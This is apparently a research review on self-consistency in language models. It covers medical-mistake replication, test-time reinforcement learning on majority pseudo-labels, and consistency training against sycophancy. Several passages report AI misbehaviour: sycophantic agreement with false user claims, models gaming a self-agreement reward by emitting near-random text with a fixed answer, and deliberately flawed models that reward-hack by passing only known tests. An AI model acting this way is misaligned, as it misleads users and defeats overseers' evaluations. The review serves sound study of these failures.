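On a yes-or-no test, 50% agreement scores 0, 75% scores 0.5 and 100% scores 1. The study covers 491 concepts and 3,951 test results. Average scores ranged from 0.91 for recognising a deliberately wrong list of attributes to −0.08 for recognising a deliberately incomplete explanation. When the researchers ran 200 tests five times each, 92% of the results matched the most common result for the same test.

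The medical mistakes come from *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025). Its researchers collected mistakes from conversations between AI doctors and patients, and had a language model rewrite the scenarios to make those mistakes more likely. Medical experts then checked the mistakes and scenarios, and another language model judged whether each tested model repeated the mistakes. In one case, a patient with heart disease reports chest tightness and asks whether it is anxiety. The mistake is to investigate anxiety first and delay telling the patient to call emergency services.

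Mancoridis and Hitzig used 215 of these mistakes, which they grouped under 49 medical concepts. For each pair of model and concept, they related the expected share of mistakes repeated, *Y*, to accuracy on medical exam questions, *A*, and self-consistency, *C*:

$$\ln\frac{Y}{1-Y} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 A + \beta_2 C$$

They estimated *β*<sub>2</sub> at 1.116, with a standard error of 0.533 that allows for similarities among results from the same model or concept. If a model repeats 50% of the mistakes, a model with the same exam accuracy but a consistency score 0.2 higher would be expected to repeat about 56%, with a 95% interval from just over 50% to about 61%.

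#### How strong is the result?

The 440 data points come from only nine or ten models. With 49 concepts, nine models would give 441 pairs and ten would give 490. According to one appendix, the researchers dropped Gemini 3 Pro from the medical analysis, but the number of models is ten in another. The published *p*-value of 0.036 relies on an approximation that works best with many models. A common correction for having so few models raises it to about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

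The result also depends on which tests go into the consistency score. Without the test on incomplete explanations, the estimate falls from 1.116 to 0.617 and is no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.24). Leaving out any one of three other tests also raises the *p*-value above 0.05.

Within a single model, self-consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes on that concept (estimate 0.147, *p* = 0.66). This could mean that the connection exists only between models, as Mancoridis and Hitzig conclude, but their measurements may also be too noisy to detect a connection within them. The consistency score for each pair of model and concept averages at most 12 results, most of which are a single yes or no. If the 12 results were unrelated, these averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.19. The actual standard deviation is 0.21, so chance could account for most of the differences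 between pairs.

Differences between models could have other explanations. Exam accuracy averaged 90%, so controlling for it may not capture much of the difference in general ability. Many of the mistakes are also failures to give urgent advice rather than false beliefs. In the original medical study, models repeated 74% of the mistakes about patient safety and triage, compared with 36% of those about medical knowledge. Companies' choices about how cautious their models should be could strongly affect the 74% figure.

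Deference, a tendency to go along with whatever a prompt suggests, may be the most serious problem. In all ten tests that ask for a judgment, the consistent answer is "yes". The judge has to agree that a valid example is valid, that an invalid one is invalid, or that a faulty explanation is faulty. A model that always said yes would get a perfect score on all ten. Such a model might also accept a patient's suggestion that chest tightness is only anxiety, which would link high consistency to medical mistakes. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they need to separate consistency from a general tendency to say yes, but they didn't test this explanation.

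#### Defining a concept and misapplying it

In an earlier study, *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked models for either an example or a non-example of a concept. In both cases, they then asked whether the result was an example. The consistent answer for a non-example was "no", so a model couldn't pass the test by always answering "yes".

One study tested whether models that can define a concept can also use it. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. But even after defining a concept correctly, the models misclassified about 27% of examples that people had labelled, and failed about 40% of tasks that required them to write or edit an example. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then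 correctly judged that the word didn't rhyme.

The published scores, converted to plain percentages, allow a comparison of self-agreement with correct use:

| Model | Disagreed with its own examples | Misclassified labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 26.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.5% | 24.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 9.5% | 28.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.5% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2-VL | 6.5% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.5% | 27% |
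| DeepSeek-R1 | 2% | 23.5% |

The rate of self-disagreement varied by a factor of 16 across models, but the error rate barely changed and had no clear relationship to consistency. DeepSeek-R1 almost never contradicted itself and GPT-4o did so on a third of its examples, yet they misapplied the concepts about equally often.

Different generator-evaluator tests can also rank the same models differently. In one test, models graded their own answers to questions they had written. OpenAI's o3-mini gave a grade that conflicted with the intended answer 33% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-4o. In another test, o3-mini disagreed with only 1.5% of its own examples, compared with 32% for GPT-4o.

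GPT-4o was the least self-consistent model in the 2025 study's test of examples and non-examples, but it scored near the maximum on several similar tests in the 2026 study. The concepts and prompts differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but a tendency to answer "yes" would explain the higher scores if the later tests partly measured it. Rerunning the 12 tests with "no" as the consistent answer half the time would show whether the link with medical mistakes remains.

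## Training models on their own majority answers

Researchers can test the link between consistency and accuracy directly by rewarding a model for agreeing with itself and watching what happens to its accuracy. Many have run this experiment since 2025, mostly in the hope of improving models on questions without an answer key. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced the best-known method, test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the test questions themselves but without their answers. Each round has four steps:

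1. The model answers a question many times (64 in the main experiments).
2. The most common final answer becomes the pseudo-label, a training label that the model itself supplies.
3. Every sample that matches the pseudo-label gets a reward of 1, and every other sample gets 0.
4. Training changes the model's parameters so that rewarded samples become more likely.

The updated model then answers again, so its next pseudo-label may be different.

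### One question in three rounds

Suppose a model answers Canberra 50% of the time, Sydney 30% and Melbourne 20% when asked for the capital of Australia. Suppose also that each round doubles the odds of the rewarded answer against each of the others. (Real updates vary in strength.) A second model starts with Canberra and Sydney the other way round. The table gives the shares for Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne, in that order:

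| | Right majority at the start | Wrong majority at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50%, 30%, 20% | 30%, 50%, 20% |
| After round 1 | 67%, 20%, 13% | 20%, 67%, 13% |
| After round 2 | 80%, 12%, 8% | 12%, 80%, 8% |
| After round 3 | 89%, 7%, 4% | 7%, 89%, 4% |

The average reward rises from 0.50 to 0.89 for both models. But the first model's accuracy rises from 50% to 89%, while the second's falls from 30% to 7%, and neither the rewards nor the agreement distinguishes the two. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that continued training of this kind pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 100%, whether or not that answer is correct.

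The example involves only one question. In practice, a model trains on many questions at once, and training on one can change its answer to another.

### Large gains without an answer key

Zuo and colleagues reported large improvements on mathematics. AIME is an American competition exam, and the 2024 test set has 30 questions. These are the accuracies of single answers before and after training:

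| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion | 7.7% → 15.8% | 32.7% → 73.0% | 24.9% → 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 12.9% → 40.2% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 7.9% → 23.3% | 60.5% → 80.5% | 31.8% → 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 7.9% → 24.0% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 4.6% → 10.0% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
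| Qwen3, 8 billion, reasoning off | 26.9% → 46.7% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

Zuo and colleagues conclude that larger models benefit more from this training because their majority answers are better. The two Qwen2.5-Math models fit this conclusion, but on AIME the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 gained hardly more than the 7-billion-parameter version.

Training raised accuracy above that of the original majority vote, which could not happen if the model only learned to repeat its original majority answers. On AMC, an easier set of competition problems, the smallest model's single-answer accuracy eventually exceeded the starting accuracy of its 16-sample vote by more than 20 percentage points.

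Some of the improvement may come from the smallest model learning to finish its solutions within the token limit rather than getting better at mathematics. Its accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2% on the easiest of the five levels of MATH-500, and from 22.3% to 39.2% on the hardest. Before training, it did worse on the easiest level than on the middle one, and its solutions to the easiest problems were the longest, averaging 2,339 tokens. The limit was 3,072 tokens, so many of these solutions were probably cut off before reaching an answer. After training, they averaged 624 tokens.

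### Right rewards from wrong labels

When the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math started training on AIME 2024, its pseudo-labels were right for only 37% of the questions, but 92% of the rewards were right. Zuo and colleagues call the reason a "lucky hit". A wrong answer should get a reward of 0, and it does whenever it differs from the pseudo-label, even if the pseudo-label is also wrong.

Suppose 64 samples contain one wrong answer ten times, the right answer twice and 52 other wrong answers that rarely repeat. The pseudo-label is wrong, so ten samples wrongly get a reward of 1 and two wrongly get 0, but the other 52 rewards, or 81%, are correct. A wrong pseudo-label gives mostly correct rewards only if the errors are scattered, as they were for this model, whose most common answer made up just 16.6% of its samples on average. In the Australian example with a wrong majority, only the 20%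 of samples that say Melbourne get the correct reward. Lucky hits become rarer as a model's errors become more consistent.

The share of correct rewards also overstates how much the training helps. The training algorithm, which most of these experiments share, compares each reward with the average for the same question. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, point out that this gives a small majority a disproportionate influence. If a share *f* of the samples match the pseudo-label, each of them gets an upward push of

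$$\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}$$

and each of the others gets a downward push of √(*f*/(1 − *f*)). With ten matches in 64, the upward push on each match is 5.4 times as strong as the downward push on each other sample. The two sides always have equal totals, so half of the total push favours the wrong answer even though 81% of the rewards are right.

### Why wrong labels can cancel out

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer the strongest explanation of why the method works despite wrong labels. Each training step adds up the updates from a whole batch of questions and applies the sum to one shared set of parameters. They found that a question's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. If the updates from wrong labels point in different directions, they largely cancel out, while the updates from right labels point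 in a common direction and add up.

Researchers scored the same samples twice, once with majority labels and once with true labels, and compared the directions of the two resulting updates. They used the cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and negative for opposed ones. After correction for sampling noise, the cosine was about 1 in all five models, which had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

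Wilson and colleagues then corrupted true labels. When they reversed 20% of the rewards at random, the cosine between the update and the true direction stayed at about 1. When they reversed the same share by a common rule, targeting the longest right solutions and the shortest wrong ones, the cosine fell to 0.29. At 31%, the update pointed slightly away from the true direction. In this account, the most important factor is whether errors resemble each other across questions. They therefore expect the method to fail on widespread misconceptions, and when training repeats the same questions until their errors accumulate.

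They also trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 20 steps and tested it on problems outside the training set. Among the hardest MATH-500 problems, the original majority was wrong on 66, and training corrected 13 of them, about three times as many as fresh sampling alone would have changed. Over all of MATH-500, the gains were:

| Training labels | Single answers | 64-sample vote |
|---|---|---|
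| The model's own majority | +23.7 points | +2.6 points |
| True answers | +26.2 points | +9.9 points |

Training on majority labels improved the accuracy of single answers nearly as much as training on true labels, but it improved the accuracy of the majority vote much less. So most of the gain in single answers came from the model giving its existing majority answers more often, and a smaller part came from new correct majorities. The experiment was short, and Wilson and colleagues note that earlier work found Qwen models improved even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

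### Early gains and later collapse

Longer training can undo the gains. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used a very similar method to train the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math, then tested the model on separate competition problems. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate as before training. With two of the three training sets, it essentially matched the peak accuracy of a model trained on the correct answers. With the third, a harder set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, accuracy peaked after roughly 400–600 steps and then fell sharply.

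The fall coincided with a jump in the reward. The model had started to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This is the easiest way to get a perfect reward, because a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself. Such a shared error also would not cancel out across a batch.

Training on the 30 questions of AIME 2024 caused no such collapse. The model settled on one answer to nearly every question and kept its accuracy. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that with so few questions, a model can reach full agreement on each one separately. Every sample then earns the same reward, so learning stops. With a large supply of new questions, training keeps pushing the model toward a shortcut that works for all of them.

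#### Agreement that outruns accuracy

Even without a collapse, agreement can rise much further than accuracy. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, trained the general 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on AIME 2024, once with majority labels and once with true ones. The share of samples that gave the majority answer grew much faster with majority labels. It soon reached its maximum, and accuracy levelled off at around the same time, after about 125 steps. The results on three tests were:

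| Test | Before training | Majority labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 59.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| AMC | 33.1% | 52.3% | 82.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 7.5% | 22.1% | 62.7% |

The last column is an upper bound rather than a fair comparison, since that model trained on the answers to the questions it was tested on and may have memorised some. Still, the gap widens from 10 points on the easiest test to 41 on the hardest, probably because harder questions produce more wrong majorities. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) found in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty across these three tests.

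#### Full agreement with no right answers

Wang and colleagues, who divided a majority's error into bias and chance variation, report the clearest failure. In one run, they trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct on the 30 questions of AIME 2025. Its pseudo-labels were almost all wrong from the start, yet the average share of samples that gave the majority answer climbed towards 100%, while accuracy fell to zero.

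The model had little accuracy to lose, because it was right only 0.8% of the time before training. Results for the method of Zuo and colleagues on the same exam suggest that the starting point matters a great deal:

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.3% | collapsed |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.8% | collapsed |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 2.4% | 3.3% |
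| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 6.1% | 17.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion | 8.0% | 15.2% |

Higher initial accuracy doesn't guarantee that the method will help, however. On 1,351 multiple-choice mathematics questions, the same method cut the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 from 39.5% to 10.9%, and Llama also collapsed on these questions after starting at 43.5%. Wang and colleagues report each model's accuracy after a fixed amount of training. Papers that report the highest accuracy reached during training will make the method look safer, because a user without an answer key couldn't identify that point.

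### Remedies without outside information

*MS-TTRL* (2026) observes that most later methods still depend on how often the model generates a given answer. They differ in how they use that frequency.

To avoid rewarding weak majorities, Yan and colleagues use an answer as a pseudo-label only if at least 37.5% of the samples give it and it leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. Their method also penalises answers that are both rare (below 12.5% of samples) and produced with above-average uncertainty. With 32 samples per question, it raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math to 26.9% on AIME 2025, compared with 16.8% for the original method. With 64 samples, the advantage shrank from 10.1 points to 3.8, which makes sense if the rule mainly filters out wrong answers that won the vote by chance.

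A wrong answer with a strong majority passes this filter. In the Australian example, Sydney starts with 50% and a lead of 20 points, so it would get the reward. If the shares then changed as in the table, Canberra would fall to 12% after two rounds, low enough for the method to start penalising the right answer.

Wang and colleagues keep every majority answer but weight each one by its reliability. Their method trains on pairs of samples, one that matches the pseudo-label and one that doesn't, and makes more cautious updates when the majority is small. It matched or beat the best of three other methods in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test. But the method treats a large majority as reliable even when it is wrong, and it also collapsed in the two AIME 2025 cases above.

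A second part of the same method stores the samples for a question when they first all agree. If the majority answer later changes, the software trains the model back towards the stored answer. Removing this part lowered one model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 58.4% to 56.3%. However, it could also make a mistake harder to correct if the first unanimous answer is wrong.

Yang and colleagues do nearly the opposite, giving less weight to questions with very few distinct answers so that the model's answers converge more slowly. They also give confident samples more weight in the vote. Together these changes raised the AIME 2024 score only from 22.1% to 23.5%, compared with 62.7% using true labels.

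Shafayat and colleagues took the pseudo-labels from a frozen copy of the original model, which made training much more stable because the model could no longer make its own labels easier to match. However, the labels stayed wrong wherever the original model's majority answer was wrong. Training on only the easiest third of the problems also delayed the collapse, but largely because it left out the problems on which majority answers are least reliable.

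### Checking answers with tools

Liao and colleagues supplement the vote with evidence from running code. A second language model turns each solution into a short Python program, and the solution passes if the program's output matches the solution's final answer. In their main setting, a solution that passes counts as five votes and any other counts as one.

This can overturn a false majority. If eight samples give a wrong answer and two give the right one, and only the right ones pass, the right answer wins by ten votes to eight. With nine wrong samples and one right one, it loses by nine to five. Even with a perfect checker, the right answer needs more than a fifth as many samples as the leading wrong one. Counting only the solutions that pass would remove this requirement, though the right answer would still have to appear in at least one sample. This alternative worked less well because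 the checker makes many mistakes. In one test, its verdicts were right 73.2% of the time.

The method beat majority labels in all 15 comparisons, though often by only one to three points. The smallest Qwen2.5-Math model reached 20.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 15.8% for majority labels and 18.3% when the second model judged solutions without running code. The second model could solve only 1.7% of the AIME problems, so few of the correct answers could have come from it. An even weaker second model, with half a billion parameters, made the labels less stable than majority voting did.

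The Python check probably catches calculation errors better than misunderstandings. Because the program follows the solution's reasoning, a misreading of the problem can carry over from the solution to the program. Liao and colleagues found that checking changed the label on 12.9% of MATH-500 questions but only 5.4% of AIME questions, even though false majorities are more common on AIME.

Logic puzzles allow a more independent check, because a solver can test a proposed answer against the puzzle's rules. On puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie, training on majority labels lowered a small model's accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%. Adding the solver raised accuracy to 78.5%.

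The remedies compare as follows:

| Remedy | Information from outside the model | Can it correct a confident false majority? |
|---|---|---|
| Abstaining on weak majorities | None | No |
| Weighting by vote reliability | None | No |
| Labels from a frozen copy | None | No, though it slows further drift |
| Stopping when accuracy peaks | A small set of known answers | No, but it can prevent a collapse |
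| Checking with tools | Results of running code or a solver | Sometimes, if a sample is right and the check is sound |

In the "No" rows, the remedy does not identify a false majority, though one may still disappear if training on other questions happens to change the model's answer, as with the 13 problems in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues. In their survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe a similar trade-off across training methods, in which feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it relies less on independent evidence. Checking the capital of Australia would require something like an atlas, because neither Python nor a logic solver would help.

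### Agreement in ordinary training

Training a model to agree with itself can make it more consistent whether its answers are right or wrong. In two of the experiments above, both models trained on 30 AIME questions and moved close to full agreement, but one kept its accuracy and the other ended with zero accuracy.

Larger models don't usually become more consistent by training on their own majority answers. When a model learns to predict text, its predictions are compared with what people wrote, and it isn't rewarded for matching its own earlier answers. If a developer then rewards answers that match a known solution, repeating a mistake isn't rewarded either. A model may still learn a misconception repeated in its training text, but the cause is the text, not a reward for agreement. The collapse experiments also used fairly small models and mostly mathematics problems, and the AIME 2025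 runs trained on the same 30 questions 240 times. The results would apply more directly to a developer who used majority labels in post-training.

Wilson and colleagues found that training on true labels also increased the share of samples matching the majority answer, almost as fast as training that rewarded such matches. But the gap between that share and accuracy, which can only be measured with an answer key, grew from 9 to 15 percentage points with majority labels and stayed at 9 to 10 with true ones.

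## Training models to answer alike across prompts

Training on majority answers rewards a model for answering the same question consistently. Other methods train on how answers to different prompts should relate, for example that a user's stated opinion shouldn't change the answer. Pres and colleagues make the broadest case for this approach. Developers usually train and grade a model one reply at a time, which misses some faults. Suppose a model tells one user that Australia's capital is Canberra, but tells another user, who believes it is Sydney, that they are right. Each reply looks plausible to someone without an answer key, who would have to compare the two to see that the user's belief changed the answer.

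They argue that consistency training is practical because judging whether two replies are compatible is often easier than writing the right reply, so language models can supply the judgments in bulk. The training also only has to favour some of the behaviour a model already shows, not teach it anything new.

### One objective for many relations

Take a set of related inputs *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x<sub>n</sub>* and the model's outputs *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y<sub>n</sub>*. Let *R* be a relation between the inputs, and *S* the relation that should then hold between the outputs. The score *φ* is −1 if *R* holds and *S* doesn't, and 0 otherwise. Training tries to raise the average score over the model's own answers:

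$$\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(x_1,\dots,x_n,\,y_1,\dots,y_n)\right]$$

An invariance is a change *g* to the input that should not affect the output, so that *f*(*g*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*). For example, adding "I think it's Sydney" to a question about Australia's capital should not change the answer. An equivariance is a change to the input that should alter the output in a matching way, so that *f*(*g*(*x*)) = *g*′(*f*(*x*)). In an example from Pres and colleagues, a model that learns Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan should then label as false any statement that contradicts this, such as that the Meiji era fell in Japan's feudal period.

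As written, the rule requires opposite labels for any two contradictory statements, which is too strict. "The capital is Sydney" and "The capital is Melbourne" contradict each other and are both false, but a model that labeled both false would lose a point.

A larger problem is that models that give different answers can all get a perfect score. Suppose a model answers Canberra 80% of the time and Sydney 20% to a neutral question, but Canberra 30% and Sydney 70% when the user favours Sydney. The probability that its answers to the two prompts match is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 38%, so its average score is −0.62. A model that always answers Canberra scores 0, the maximum, but so does one that always answers Sydney or one that always declines to answer.

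Pres and colleagues warn about such degenerate solutions and say that consistency training shouldn't operate alone. They combine it with a second objective, *L*, and a weight, *λ*:

$$\max_\theta \; \left[\, L(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[\phi] \,\right]$$

Here *θ* stands for the model's parameters. Whether the model becomes consistently right depends largely on the choice of *L*. If *L* rewards known correct answers, training favours Canberra. If *L* only penalises drift from the original model, which is another of their suggestions, training favours whatever answer the original model tended to give. They don't settle whether strict consistency would hurt tasks that call for flexibility, and they don't argue for perfectly consistent models.

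### Sycophancy as inconsistency

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. A sycophantic model answers the same question differently across prompts that differ only in the user's stated opinion. Since an opinion can be useful evidence, a changed answer is a fault only when the model gives up a well-founded answer because the user disagrees.

*Study*, a 2026 press release from University of Arizona News, describes tests of seven models in long conversations with repeated false claims. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm a false claim and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement within one conversation. All seven were easier to sway on obscure topics, which fits the earlier finding that models are more consistent about famous people's birth dates. DeepSeek-R1 was rated the easiest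 to argue out of its position, mainly because its sarcastic replies were hard to classify. All seven models were old by the time the results appeared.

#### Training on the answer to the neutral question

In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) ask GPT-3.5 a multiple-choice question and keep its reasoning and answer. They then add a remark in which the user suggests one of the options, and train the model to give its original reply to the altered prompt. The method needs no answer key because the training target is the model's own reply. The researchers pick the suggested option at random, so it is sometimes right and the model doesn't just learn to reject whatever the user suggests.

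For most kinds of pressure, they measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong option when the prompt pushed it there. The "Are you sure?" test instead counts how often the model abandoned an answer that had been right, and the last test counts how often it changed its verdict when two replies swapped places. A control model trained on its own replies to neutral prompts only. The training used just the first kind of pressure in this table:

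| Pressure in the prompt | Before | Control | Bias-augmented training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user suggests a wrong option | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| The user asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| An earlier example contains a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| The prompt includes an argument for a wrong option | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| The two replies swap places | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of the eight kinds not used in training | 43% | 38% | 27% |

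The researchers calculated that the training cut the effect of a direct suggestion by 86% and the other effects by an average of 37%. The control also improved on most tests, so some of the gain came just from retraining the model on its own replies.

The training didn't improve the model's accuracy on neutral prompts, which was 62.9% before training and 61.5% after. Even perfect training of this kind would only make a model as accurate under pressure as it is without pressure, and the model would repeat its remaining wrong answers as consistently as its right ones. The gain also didn't extend to paraphrases. Across ten rewordings of each question, the entropy of the answers was 1.10 bits for both the trained model and the control, slightly worse than the original model's 1.01.

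#### Training on internal activations

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested this method on newer models and added one that works on activations, the numbers a network computes at each layer as it reads a prompt. Activation consistency training makes the activations for the prompt with the opinion resemble the original model's activations for the prompt without it. If *h<sub>t,l</sub>* is the activation at token *t* and layer *l*, training minimises

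$$\text{average over } t,l \text{ of } \left\| h_{t,l}(\text{with opinion}) - h^{\text{original}}_{t,l}(\text{without opinion}) \right\|^2$$

The average covers only the stretch of text at the end of the prompt that both versions share.

Before training, the researchers tested whether this could work by copying the neutral activations into a small Gemma 2 model as it read the other prompt. The share of questions on which the model avoided the user's wrong option rose from 49% to 86%. This is close to the most that could be expected, because the model got 61% of ordinary four-option questions right. If its errors were spread evenly, it would choose any particular wrong option about 13% of the time even if it ignored the user.

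The next table compares the two training methods with a ceiling calculated in the same way. It shows the share of MMLU questions on which each model avoided the user's wrong option.

| Model | Before | Bias-augmented | Activation | Rough ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 87% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 92% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 89% |
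| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 97% |

The better method for each model closed between 30% and 55% of the gap to the ceiling. Accuracy on unmodified questions changed by less than 3 points. The larger Gemma models were less sycophantic from the start, although Irpan and colleagues cite earlier work in which sycophancy increased with model size and instruction tuning.

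Both methods take the model's behaviour on the neutral prompt as the standard. Irpan and colleagues warn that if that behaviour is bad, the training can make a model consistently unsafe. In a separate experiment on harmful requests, they kept only examples where the model had refused the plain request. Models may also learn to ignore too much. Both research groups tested sycophancy with wrong suggestions, so their results don't show whether the trained models also became slower to accept correct ones.

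### Making answers compatible with each other

Other methods look for answers that fit together and train the model on them. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (2024) describes a way to make a model logically consistent and complete. A complete model that assigns high probability to a statement also assigns high probability to its consequences. The method starts from seed documents, which can come from a trusted source, a user or the model itself. The model generates statements that follow from each seed or contradict it, and then trains on a compatible selection.

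In one example, the model starts with the false seed "Country music originated in the United Kingdom" and derives that the UK is famous for country music. A contradiction with a statement the model rates as more likely to be true could expose the false seed. If the model also rates the consequences as likely, training on them would spread the error to related questions.

Wen and colleagues developed internal coherence maximisation, described in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), to label data without human help. Given many questions with proposed answers, the algorithm searches for a set of true-or-false labels with a high score:

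$$\text{score} = \alpha \sum_i \log P(\text{label}_i \mid \text{all the other labelled examples}) \;-\; \text{number of contradictions}$$

The first part of the score is high if the model can predict each label from the others, and *α* sets its weight. The search begins with a few random labels, then adds or changes labels one at a time and repairs contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck. The model then trains on the resulting labels.

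Training on these labels worked about as well as training on correct labels for checking mathematics solutions and judging truthfulness. For judging which of two chatbot replies was better, it outperformed training on crowd workers' labels. Wen and colleagues report that the method can't find a distinction that isn't already salient to the model, such as one person's liking for poems that mention the sun. It also struggles with long inputs, because many labelled examples have to fit into one prompt. The first limitation helps to explain the successes, because the search finds a distinction that is already salient, and on these tasks that distinction was close to truth or quality.

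### An experiment on deliberately flawed models

What happens when the model's own behaviour is a poor standard? Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this directly at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. They built 108 flawed models out of seven open ones with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each had one of four flaws:

- Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task, for example by writing code that only handles the known test cases.
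- Emergent misalignment means broadly harmful behaviour that appears after narrow training, in this case on risky financial advice.
- A spurious correlation is a false shortcut. These models learned to rate a restaurant review as positive if it mentioned "ambiance".
- The sycophantic models learned from arithmetic problems in which the user's answer was always right. In the test, the user's answer was wrong.

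The flawed models then went through consistency training. Five of the seven methods have the model write new training answers:

| Method | How it produces a training answer |
|---|---|
| Self-confidence | Samples three answers and keeps the one the model finds most probable |
| Diverse decoding | Generates answers in three different ways and lets a separate ranking model choose |
| Multi-view consistency | Keeps an answer only if it matches the answer given with step-by-step reasoning or in a structured format |
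| Self-refinement | Has the model revise its own draft |
| Self-rewarding | Has the model grade its answer, and trains on the answer together with the grade |

The other two methods were bias-augmented and activation consistency training. The last three columns of the next table show the average change in percentage points for models of up to 20 billion parameters. The first of these columns gives the range across the five methods above.

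| Flaw | Average rate before | Runs in which it fell | Five answer-writing methods | Bias-augmented | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76% | 63% | −27.7 to −1.5 | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | 18% | 72% | −5.3 to +0.2 | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Spurious correlation | 40% | 50% | −3.9 to +2.5 | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | 78% | 25% | −1.7 to +7.8 | +10.0 | +18.8 |

Reward hacking and emergent misalignment usually fell and sycophancy usually rose, though individual runs varied a great deal. Diverse decoding had the largest average effect on reward hacking among the five methods, but the standard deviation was as large as the effect.

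After bias-augmented and activation training, which produced the largest reductions in reward hacking, the models' average accuracy on MMLU was 26% and 28%, barely above guessing, compared with about 52% after the other methods. If these averages are right, some models may have stopped reward hacking because they had lost most of their general ability. But the paper's breakdown of accuracy by model doesn't match these averages, so it is hard to know how much the training damaged the models.

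Both of these methods had reduced sycophancy in the earlier experiments. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to their models already being sycophantic, so that even the answers to clean prompts were often sycophantic. This explanation seems incomplete, because their example of a clean prompt only asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, with no opinion for the model to agree with. The rise under bias-augmented training was also not statistically significant.

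#### When selection spreads a flaw

Some of these methods draw several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani prove when this makes a flaw more common. Let *Y* be one ordinary answer and *Y*\* the highest-scoring of *k* independent answers. Let *M* be 1 if an answer shows the flaw and 0 if it doesn't, and let *η*(*s*) be the chance that an answer with score *s* shows it:

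$$\eta(s) = P(M = 1 \mid S = s)$$

If *η* never falls as the score rises, then

$$P(M(Y^*) = 1) \ge P(M(Y) = 1)$$

and drawing more answers can only keep the flaw as common or make it more so. If *η* never rises with the score, both results reverse. In plain words, selection spreads a flaw when the answers that score well are also the ones more likely to have it.

Suppose half of a model's answers get a high score and half get a low one, and that 50% of the high-scoring answers and 30% of the low-scoring ones are flawed. A single answer is then flawed 40% of the time. If the highest-scoring of three answers is chosen, it comes from the high-scoring group seven times out of eight, so it is flawed 0.875 × 50% + 0.125 × 30% = 47.5% of the time. This rate approaches 50% as the number of answers grows.

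#### The effect of retraining by itself

The scores had little to do with the flaws in most of the combinations that Africa and Mani measured, where the share of flawed answers differed by less than 10 points between the lowest and highest scores. Their theorem implies that selection should then have had little effect, but reward hacking changed substantially.

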